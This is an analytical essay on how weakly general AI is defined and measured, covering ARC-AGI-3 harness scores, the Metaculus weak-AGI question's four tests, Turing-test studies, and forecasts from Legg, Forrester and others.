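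The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle. Its evidence came from tests with and without a *harness*, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and turns during a test. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built by hand, so the model could evidently read that game's grid well enough. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The Foundation concluded that much of the success in the first game came from the researchers' knowledge, and it bars such harnesses from its official leaderboard.

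### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results, which come from the 55 private games that the organisation uses to test commercial models. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense older material when the record gets too long.

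| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its earlier reasoning available, Astra did almost equally well at every effort setting. So most of the points it lost in the Standard harness were probably lost because that reasoning was missing, not because Astra couldn't work out the games. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

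An older OpenAI model had already shown the same effect. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official test because the harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI got 38.3% by retaining the reasoning and condensing old material. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, since the increase is nearly fivefold but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a tripling. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official test.

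Chollet accepted settings of this kind as fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. That seems right, because the Duke harness contained a strategy for the games, while the Provider Adapter only stops the model from forgetting its own work. The human players could remember why they had pressed a key two minutes earlier, so 99.9% is the better figure for comparing Astra with people. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. It also measures how well a model can write down what it has learned, which matters for longer jobs.

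ARC Prize believes Astra is real progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite way to win, unlike most situations outside a game. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less cautious. He said people may look back and decide that AGI was created around now, and that "it might be about this model".

Independent researchers object that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (8 October 2026). The objection is weak for the ARC-AGI-3 result if ARC Prize was still using its launch prompt, which told every model only that it was playing a game and should try to win. On 28 October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores.

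### Did Astra learn the games or prepare for them?

Astra's low action counts show that it needed little experience during the test, but not how much relevant knowledge it already had. ARC Prize can keep its games secret and avoid familiar symbols, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data. It also released the first sample games in July 2025, more than a year before Astra came out.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder compared this with its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Anthropic's own Fable 5 and another company's Kimi K3. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned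 them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzle games of the same general type, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games would also guess some rules in advance, so such preparation doesn't rule out learning. But it makes the action count a misleading measure of learning, because knowledge from training has replaced exploration during the test. Astra's results are open to the same doubt. Puzzles that combine rules in unfamiliar ways would be a good test, especially if no company had known the format in advance.

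### How much should memory count?

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over the course of one game, but a bookkeeper also has to remember on Friday what she learned on Monday. *A Definition of AGI*, a battery based on human intelligence tests, treats this as a separate ability called long-term memory storage. To pass, a system has to retain information, such as the gist of a story, the steps of a procedure or a user's corrections, and use it later. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on this ability. They still totaled 27% and 57%, because the total is an equally weighted average of ten areas. A system that could store nothing new could therefore reach 90%.

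Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one area should not make up for failure in another. The paper uses a family of averages that penalise uneven scores to different degrees, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low scores. Averaged over the whole family, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

The family includes the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16% for GPT-5. If the model's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, the ordinary average would rise by three percentage points, but the geometric mean would rise to about 54%. This fits the idea that a learner with no lasting memory is missing something that knowledge can't replace.

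The exact figures are less trustworthy because they depend on the tiny number. If GPT-5's memory score were 1%, a difference no user would notice, its geometric mean would be about 39%. Fourati is right that an average can hide a complete failure, but reporting the memory score separately would be simpler.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer definitions based on learning to definitions based on performance. They consider performance-based definitions impossible to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing. They propose measuring only how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A system with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also do tasks that people cannot.

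However, whether a system learns faster than people can depend on how speed is measured. Astra needed about half as many actions as people did, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so at that rate people could attempt more than 25 times as many games for the same money.

### Does learning count if the weights never change?

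Astra's weights don't change while it plays a game. Everything it picks up is in its current input, or context. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and disagree about whether it is learning in the full sense.

Chollet's 2019 framework seems to allow a language model with fixed weights, taken together with its context, to count as a learner. The framework separates a learner, whose internal state changes with feedback, from the *skill program* it produces, which is a frozen snapshot of what the learner can do at one task. For an ordinary neural network, the training process is the learner and the finished network is the snapshot. A language model's fixed weights alone are also a snapshot. But during a game, the context changes with every move, and the model uses it to make better moves. The framework doesn't require the changing state to be the weights, so the context can be that state.

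Kriuk's stricter standard requires an "artificial adaptive intelligence" to do well at a wide range of tasks without any settings that a human has to tune. He counts choosing a prompt, a fine-tuning rate or the documents to retrieve as tuning, so a person who carefully picks examples for a model is doing part of its adapting. This point applies well to much everyday use of language models, but less to ARC-AGI-3, where the model has to find its own examples by pressing keys.

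Kriuk also wants a system to change its own structure to suit a problem. He complains that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, remains a transformer even when a decision tree would work better. But people learn to use a decision tree without their brains turning into one. A requirement that might exclude people is a poor test for a general learner. Kriuk says no system meets his full definition yet.

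### The saxophone objection

A stronger objection is that in-context learning doesn't last. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get only one attempt. When the first student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. No student ever learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

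Patel thinks users are in this position with language models. When he co-writes an essay with one, its suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs, then improve as he rewrites them. When the session ends, the model loses what it learned about his taste. His human editors, by contrast, keep noticing small things and improving. He concludes that the lack of continual learning prevents models from doing employees' work, even where they start out better than the average person.

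One reply is that a model can keep everything in a long context. The 2026 ARC-AGI-3 results support this up to a point, since both OpenAI models did far better when they kept their reasoning. But Patel had already accepted that models improve within a session. The games take people minutes, and a model starts each one afresh, so these results provide little evidence about a job that takes six months to learn.

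Another reply is that the model can write notes. Patel doubts that a text summary can hold such detailed experience. He reports that the coding tool Claude Code often undid a hard-won improvement after condensing its session, because the summary left out the reason for it. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved, which gives a rough measure of how much notes can keep.

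Astra's notes were unusually good. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its planned moves. A grid game suits such notes because its rules are exact and its objects have coordinates. If Astra still lost more than a third of its score in a grid game, notes are unlikely to be enough for learning an editor's taste, let alone a saxophonist's breathing. But a lot of office work consists of rules and facts that people already write down, and notes should work better for it.

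Retraining would change the weights themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Current AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks both are differences of degree and already shrinking. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies hadn't made this easy to use. Another commenter, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, expected developers to start with weekly training runs that include data from real jobs, then move to daily ones.

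Patel answers that his editors improved without anyone building a training exercise for each part of their work. If engineers have to collect the data, design the reward and start the run, the company can learn new tasks, but the model can't learn them on its own. Even slow retraining would be enough for weak AGI if the model could do all this itself. Patel thought such a self-run training loop was possible but very hard. Greenblatt and the other commenter replied with arguments about what should work, but neither offers an experiment in which a model learns a job this way.

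### Frozen skills

A November 2025 post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", uses AlphaStar as its main example. This DeepMind system reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. By the post's generous estimate, a human professional practices for 23 years, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

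Some top players also believed that they had learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The post argues that AlphaStar would be favoured over five games in one sitting, but a human would be favoured over a hundred games in a month. AlphaStar couldn't change in response, so its skill lasted only as long as its opponents didn't change how they played. When people say that a person can play StarCraft, they mean that she can also cope with a new strategy.

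The last point is a good one, and most benchmarks ignore it. But the figure of 2,500 depends on which experience is counted. It includes nearly all of AlphaStar's practice, but only the human's time with StarCraft, not her childhood or the evolution of her brain. Comparing Astra's action count on ARC-AGI-3 with that of human players has the opposite bias. It includes the few minutes the humans spend on each game and the moves Astra makes in it, but none of the enormous amount of text and practice in Astra's training. Chollet's formula includes both prior knowledge and experience for this reason, but nobody has measured both for Astra.

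Newer evidence has made some of the post's other claims outdated. The post said that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The post also said that AI can learn only from huge amounts of data. That still fairly describes how developers train models, but Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. The claim that fixed weights prevent lasting improvement has held up better, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model improves from month to month.

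The table shows a verdict for each definition with a pass mark or clear target. Chollet's 2019 measure is a scale, so it has neither.

| Definition | Requirement | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI as a general learner | Learn a very wide variety of tasks, at any speed | Arguably, for tasks that fit in one session; unproven for skills that take weeks |
| AGI according to ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Astra matches people on actions in ARC-AGI-3; unproven elsewhere |
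| *A Definition of AGI* | Score 100% across ten areas of human ability | GPT-5 did not (57%, with 0% for memory storage) |
| Fourati's rescoring | Score highly in all ten areas at once | GPT-5 did not (24%) |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Learn to exceed people at anything important they can do | Unproven |
| Artificial adaptive intelligence (Kriuk) | Do well at varied tasks with no human-tuned settings | No |
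| Learning on the job (Dwarkesh Podcast) | Improve at office work over months, as an employee does | Not in June 2025; ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test it |

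## What does the Metaculus question on weakly general AI test, and has any system passed it?

The best-known forecasting question on weak AGI opened on 18 January 2020. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus forecasters when a single AI system would be able to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. About 1,800 people have made forecasts. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as unresolved, and the median forecast was September 2027.

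Anthony originally called such a system an AGI. An early copy of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, contains the same four tests, word for word, as a copy from March 2023, Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). So the name of the event changed in those three years, but the event didn't. Anthony had written in the early version that AGI is difficult to define, and that his tests set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another question on the site, about machines matching human intelligence. The new title is a fairer description. Anyone who quotes an early forecast from this question as a forecast of AGI is really quoting a forecast about these tests:

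| Test | What the system must do | Limit on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass one "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | None |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set of these language puzzles | None |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of human students (600 points in 2016), using only images of the exam pages | Fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, at least originally |
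| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms | The equivalent of less than 100 hours of play |

A system can pass the Turing, Winograd and SAT tests with skills it already has. Only the Montezuma's Revenge test requires it to learn something new, and a modern model may not have to learn much to pass that test.

### One system and a panel of three

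Anthony also required the system to be "unified", meaning integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or to report its progress while it plays the game. He wanted to exclude a bundle of specialist programs, each built for one test. This was demanding in 2020, because the programs that played Atari games couldn't hold a conversation and the leading language models couldn't see. Now a single commercial model can read, talk and interpret images.

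Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, posted in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four requirements. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Even if he was right about each, these are three different models, and his count doesn't show that any one of them could pass all three tests. A newer model can probably do whatever the older ones did, but somebody would still have to demonstrate it or vouch for it.

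The question can resolve after a direct demonstration, or after a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system could pass. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice, rather than Metaculus's administrators, decide by majority vote.

The answer is then the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, not the date of the ruling, so a vote in 2028 could produce an answer in 2026. This is one reason a forecaster could sensibly put some probability on dates that had already passed. The crowd did so in late October 2026, when its lower quartile was 23 September.

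### A Turing test without a contest

The Loebner Prize was an annual competition for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a forum post from May 2023, describes its 2018 finals. There were four judges, four bots and four humans. In each of four rounds, every judge spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one human by instant message. To win silver, a bot had to fool half the judges.

With only four judges, luck matters a lot. Suppose a bot imitates people so well that each judge can only guess, and the judges decide independently. The bot would then have an 11 in 16 chance, or 69%, of fooling at least two judges and winning silver. To win silver in nine contests out of ten, it would need a 68% chance of fooling each judge, so it would have to seem more human than the real people did. Anthony wants a system that passes "reliably", but he doesn't specify how often it must pass.

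The Loebner Prize's organisers switched to a format without judges in 2019 and then ended the competition. As a result, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" on 27 October 2021, about a month after opening. The weak-AGI question doesn't depend on the prize in the same way, since it only requires a test of the same type, but someone has to decide which tests are similar enough.

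The best evidence that AI has passed such a test comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, who released their study in 2025 and published it in *PNAS* in May 2026. In this kind of test, the judge talks to two hidden participants at the same time, one a person and the other a machine, as PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* explains. Jones and Bergen's judges were undergraduates and paid online volunteers, who played 1,023 five-minute games, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human*.

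When Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human in 73% of games. Without a persona, the figure was about 36%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges took Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B for the human in 56% of games.

If each Loebner judge were as easy to fool as these volunteers, GPT-4.5 with its persona would win silver in about 94% of contests. Even without the persona it would win in 45%, so a single win would mean little. But the Loebner judges were experts with 25 minutes, and even a longer replication of the San Diego study lasted only 15. Metaculus administrators have also said that, based on old transcripts in which judges gave the chatbots Winograd schemas, they interpret the Loebner standard as an adversarial test by reasonably well-informed judges. The San Diego result therefore probably satisfies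 the requirement as most people would read it, but not as the administrators do.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who notices a weak point can keep asking about it, whereas the questions on an SAT paper are fixed. The post adds that a bot must hide its strengths, and quotes Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018. He thought "no idea" would be a more human answer to a question about Norway's population than the exact figure. This probably partly explains why the persona helped GPT-4.5.

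The argument is sound, but the post overestimates ordinary judges. In its author's experience, an unpractised judge can typically recognise a bot within two minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a human or a language model. When the partner was a bot, players identified it only 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Experts may do far better, since they know what to ask.

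Forecasters seem to think Anthony's Turing test is easier than the hardest version people have proposed. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median date of May 2029, while the median for weak AGI was October 2027. Weak AGI requires passing Anthony's test, so a consistent forecaster who thought the two tests were equally hard could not put weak AGI first. But only 175 people had forecast the long test, about a tenth as many as had forecast weak AGI, so the difference could also come from who answered.

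However hard it is, a Turing test mostly measures skill the model already has. The model learns to chat like a person during training, and the persona prompt tells it which person to imitate. *RogueAI* (2026) states that language models "routinely pass the imitation game in casual settings", and that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. The criteria don't require a test of learning, but an informed judge with 25 minutes could run one by inventing a card game, teaching it to both contestants and watching how they play.

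### Two written tests

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that the reader needs common sense to interpret. In "The vase wouldn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", the word "it" refers to the vase. If the last word were "low", "it" would refer to the cupboard. With two possible answers, guessing gets 50% on average, so a system can score about 90% by knowing 80% of the answers and guessing the rest. The test measures stored knowledge about objects and people, and a system learns nothing new by answering the puzzles.

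Mollick's claim that GPT-3 passed is doubtful. Anthony suggested WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles from which its creators removed those that word associations alone could solve. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored about 78% on it, and in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5%. Today's best models could probably reach 90%, but this is an inference from how much models have improved since then, not a test result.

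Systems seem able enough to pass the SAT test, but the reported result doesn't quite match Anthony's wording. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, better than about 89% of test-takers and well above the 75th percentile Anthony requires. OpenAI gave it the questions as text, with pictures only where a question needed them, while Anthony wants the system to read the pages as images. Current models read pages well enough to meet this requirement easily, and models that can do research mathematics are unlikely to fail at school algebra.

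The limit on training data is more of a problem. Anthony originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, but any amount of other mathematics. He evidently wanted to know whether mathematical skill would carry over to an exam the system had hardly practised, which would have made this partly a test of generalisation.

The limit was still in the text in March 2023, but later versions in circulation omit it. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, for instance, lists the percentile and the page images but includes nothing about training. Metaculus may have dropped the limit, or people may have shortened the text when they copied it.

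The difference could decide whether the question resolves. Without the limit, a model only has to do well in an exam that GPT-4 would very likely have passed in 2023, but perhaps no leading model qualifies if the limit applies. Developers train their models on much of the public web, which is full of old SAT papers and practice books. To resolve the question, a developer would have to search its own data and vouch for the result, or train a new model without the papers at enormous cost.

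### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through the rooms of an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and long falls. Scoring the first points takes a long series of correct moves, so programs that learn from their score get almost no feedback at the start. This made the game notorious among researchers who train AI by trial and error.

The limit of 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames at the usual 60 frames a second. In 2018 OpenAI built an agent that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It needed about two billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play, to explore most of the rooms. For such systems, the time limit was much harder to meet than the number of rooms. The limit is generous for a person. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, allows less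 than 30 minutes.

*Atari-GPT* (2024) tested the language models GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and Claude 3 Haiku on Atari games without training them on the games. It found that they could not yet play, partly because they misread where things were on the screen.

koratkar (2025) ran an informal test in January 2025 with Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a computer by looking at the screen. He had another model write a one-level platform game that he considered about as complex, in the abstract, as the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and adjusted the graphics so that Operator could see them. Operator spent seven minutes failing. After four hints, it reached the goal. The most important was that the ladder worked even though Operator couldn't see itself climbing.

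Koratkar concluded that AI had now satisfied the Montezuma's Revenge requirement as Anthony originally intended it. This is hard to accept, because the requirement is to learn from "just visual inputs", and Operator needed a person to tell it what was happening on the screen. Koratkar also thought the real game's graphics and timing were far beyond Operator. He was understandably impressed by how it corrected its mistakes and used his advice, but because it had that advice, it was not exploring alone.

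GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger player. Notebookcheck describes how a user called CozyBlaze had it complete *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 3,300 tool calls, which would have cost less than $600 at OpenAI's normal prices. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that Astra won that game on 21 September, on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. *NetHack* is a dungeon game so difficult that Kenny has never won it. Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny didn't read the code. In January he had believed that a model would need a carefully handmade harness to win.

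Astra's play in these two other games makes it plausible that it could get through 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. The *Portal* run also raises an awkward question about timing, because the software froze the game whenever Astra needed to think, then let it continue while Astra's next moves played out in real time. The run produced about 24 hours of raw footage, which CozyBlaze cut to about two.

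The question may allow a system to pause Montezuma's Revenge while it works out its next move. Anthony's limit of "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play" seems to count how much of the game the system experiences, so paused time shouldn't use up any of it. Pausing does remove the need for quick reactions, which are a large part of the game for people, and a strict panel could decide that software that pauses the game isn't part of the "standard controls". But if the purpose is to see whether a system can learn, one that works out each room slowly should still pass.

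### Does it count if the system already knows the map?

Montezuma's Revenge came out in the 1980s, and its layout never changes. Fans have been writing maps and walkthroughs for decades, and some are probably in the training data of any model trained on much of the web. Anthony limited the number of SAT exams in the training data but not the number of walkthroughs. His 100-hour limit applies only to playing the game, so, taken literally, the rules would let Astra pass even if it had learned the whole route beforehand.

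This is defensible, because a person who reads a strategy guide still has to learn the game, and nobody would accuse her of cheating if she then explored every room. Kenny chose *NetHack* because "knowing what to do and actually doing it are very different things". He had seen models explain a rule of the game perfectly and then fail to apply it. He let Astra consult anything, including the game's source code, and Astra still needed three attempts.

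The defence works better for *NetHack* than for *Montezuma's Revenge*. *NetHack* generates a new dungeon for every game, so a player can look up the rules but not the route. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the route is most of what a player has to discover. Finding 24 rooms in 100 hours would have been strong evidence of efficient learning in the older trial-and-error agents, which started with no knowledge of the game, but it is much weaker evidence in a model that has read the walkthrough.

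To test whether a model can learn the game or depends on the walkthrough, someone could rearrange the rooms, redraw the objects and swap the controls, then give the model the same 100 hours. A model that depended on the walkthrough would do much worse, while one that could learn from the screen would need only a little more play. ARC Prize did something similar by inventing its own games, and Astra did very well on them. That result is better evidence of learning than completing the original Montezuma's Revenge would be, but it would not help resolve the Metaculus question.

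### Resolved in spirit?

Koratkar thinks the question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, appeared. But GPT-3 couldn't play Atari and Agent57 couldn't read, so Anthony's "unified" condition rules out counting them together. Koratkar also believed that the Turing test had to last two hours, but that requirement belongs to Metaculus's harder question about the "first general AI system", whose criteria Longterm Wiki reproduces. In that harder question's test, judges and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and a single well-designed demonstration is enough.

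The case that a system has passed in substance is much stronger in late 2026 than it was when he wrote. A model like Astra very probably has the language and mathematical skills needed for the two written tests. An older, weaker model has already fooled ordinary people in conversation, and Astra has finished games that look at least as demanding as the Atari one. If Anthony had described such a system to AI researchers in January 2020, most of them would probably have agreed that it met his idea of weakly general AI. It is still uncertain whether its Turing test had the right judges, whether its training data contained too many SAT papers, and whether it explored the 24 rooms under acceptable conditions.

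On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market based on the Metaculus question, one trader bet on "no" because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified" requirements. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, closed with a crowd forecast of 60%, and its 791 forecasters were still waiting for a ruling in late 2024.

A forecaster on the weak-AGI question therefore has to predict more than AI progress, including whether anyone will assemble informed judges for a contest that no longer exists, whether a developer will make a statement about SAT papers, and how strict the panel will be. Backdating the answer removes the delay while the panel deliberates, but not the delay before somebody runs the tests or makes the claim. If she expects weak AGI in 2026 but expects nobody to demonstrate it on Anthony's terms until 2028, she should forecast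 2028.

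## When do people expect a weak AGI, and are they forecasting the same thing?

On 30 October 2025, the Metaculus median on Anthony's question was 17 October 2027. A year later it was September 2027. During that year, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president suggested that the model might be AGI, yet the median for *weak* AGI moved only about a month earlier. A year without a resolution moves the median later and better models move it earlier, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. Forecasters may also have decided that the question no longer required a better model to resolve. If all it lacks is a panel of informed judges and a statement about SAT papers, Astra's abilities would hardly change the date.

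Other people's dates for AGI range from 2026 to 2047, and some sceptics give no date. Few of these people define AGI by Anthony's four tests, so their dates can differ even when they expect the same technology.

### A proto-AGI by 2019

The deadline for one forecast of a weak general learner has already passed. On 31 December 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, wrote that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", but gave no probability. He meant a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language that had essentially learned these abilities rather than having them programmed in. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. His description doesn't require the system to match a person at anything.

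The eight years ran out at the end of 2019, and Legg's forecast had failed because no single system had all these abilities. In an online discussion of the forecast, one reader asked how close researchers were. Another replied that nobody seemed to have tried to build such a system, but that rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed separately. This was a fair description, since by then separate neural networks could label photographs, transcribe speech and write passable paragraphs, and OpenAI had trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

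Opinion shifted in 2022 after DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. One reader thought Gato qualified as a weak AGI and that Legg's forecast had been surprisingly close, and guessed that someone could have built such a system in 2019 if they had really tried. Another thought Gato confirmed Legg's forecast, but three years late.

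The guess about 2019 is plausible, because Gato had about 1.2 billion adjustable weights and OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. But Legg had predicted that the system would exist, not just that it could be built. Calling Gato a success is also a little generous, because it didn't process sound, and it learned mainly by imitating recorded examples of its tasks, which left it weak at new problems.

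In late 2026, most of Legg's description looks modest. Commercial models see, listen and speak, and Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Only movement is still debatable, because Astra mostly presses keys, although Google has built robot controllers on its Gemini models. Depending on how strictly one reads the list, the proto-AGI therefore arrived between 2022 and 2026, three to seven years later than Legg predicted.

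People's standards have risen since then. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, around when Legg's deadline passed. Vinyals thinks they still can't learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

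Even the term "proto-AGI" has become more demanding. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) applies it to Astra. He considers Astra a major advance but thinks nobody has yet shown that it can handle everyday life as reliably as a person, invent freely, or outperform workers in most paid jobs. Legg's proto-AGI of 2011 required none of these abilities.

An interviewer also asked Legg in 2011 for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He said we would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived, and transfer its understanding from one game to another. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 meet much of the learning part. They don't show transfer between games, because the model starts each game afresh. If we counted the milestone as met in September 2026 anyway, it would point to human-level AI by 2031.

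### Is it already here?

The research and advisory company Forrester now judges that Astra has reached the first stage of AGI. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (September 2026) defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester expects AGI to come in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. In August 2025, it predicted that the competent stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030.

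Astra meets the criterion for tool-building because it wrote its own code libraries while playing unfamiliar games. It barely meets the one for learning, because it loses what it learned when the run ends. Forrester calls collaboration the "thin leg" because current models can clarify a goal through conversation but can't adapt to a colleague over months.

These are reasonable observations about Astra, but the label "competent AGI" is odd. Forrester says a competent AGI works effectively "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. A system that only had to do that would not be general in the ordinary sense, or by Forrester's own definition. Forrester also writes that this stage came a year earlier than anybody thought remotely possible, although the range it had published included 2026.

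Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. That figure is his estimate of how much of the progress toward AGI has been made, not a probability, so it doesn't imply a date. He also expected AGI within the next couple of years, in a form that would still be "jagged", or uneven, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

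Live Science reports that at Astra's launch he suggested people may later date AGI to around that time. Nobody can check that yet, because it depends on what people will decide to call AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. Neither benchmark compares Astra directly with human workers, but a system that fails at more than half of such workflows is unlikely to outperform people at most paid work.

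Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" three days after the launch without defining the term. Months earlier he had told an interviewer that AGI already existed, defining it as an AI agent that creates an app which briefly goes viral and is worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. One lucky product would satisfy his definition, so his claim is compatible with almost any forecast about general learners or human-equivalent AI.

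ARC Prize, whose test Astra did well on, is more cautious. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet" (quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, agrees that the result is impressive but not proof of AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he writes that the key question is how robust Astra's abilities are, and he expects it to fail often on open-ended real-world tasks.

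### Legg's two kinds of AGI

Legg now avoids some of this confusion by giving dates for more than one level of AGI. He told the mathematician Hannah Fry that there is a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people do. "Full AGI" would cover the full range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, or 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

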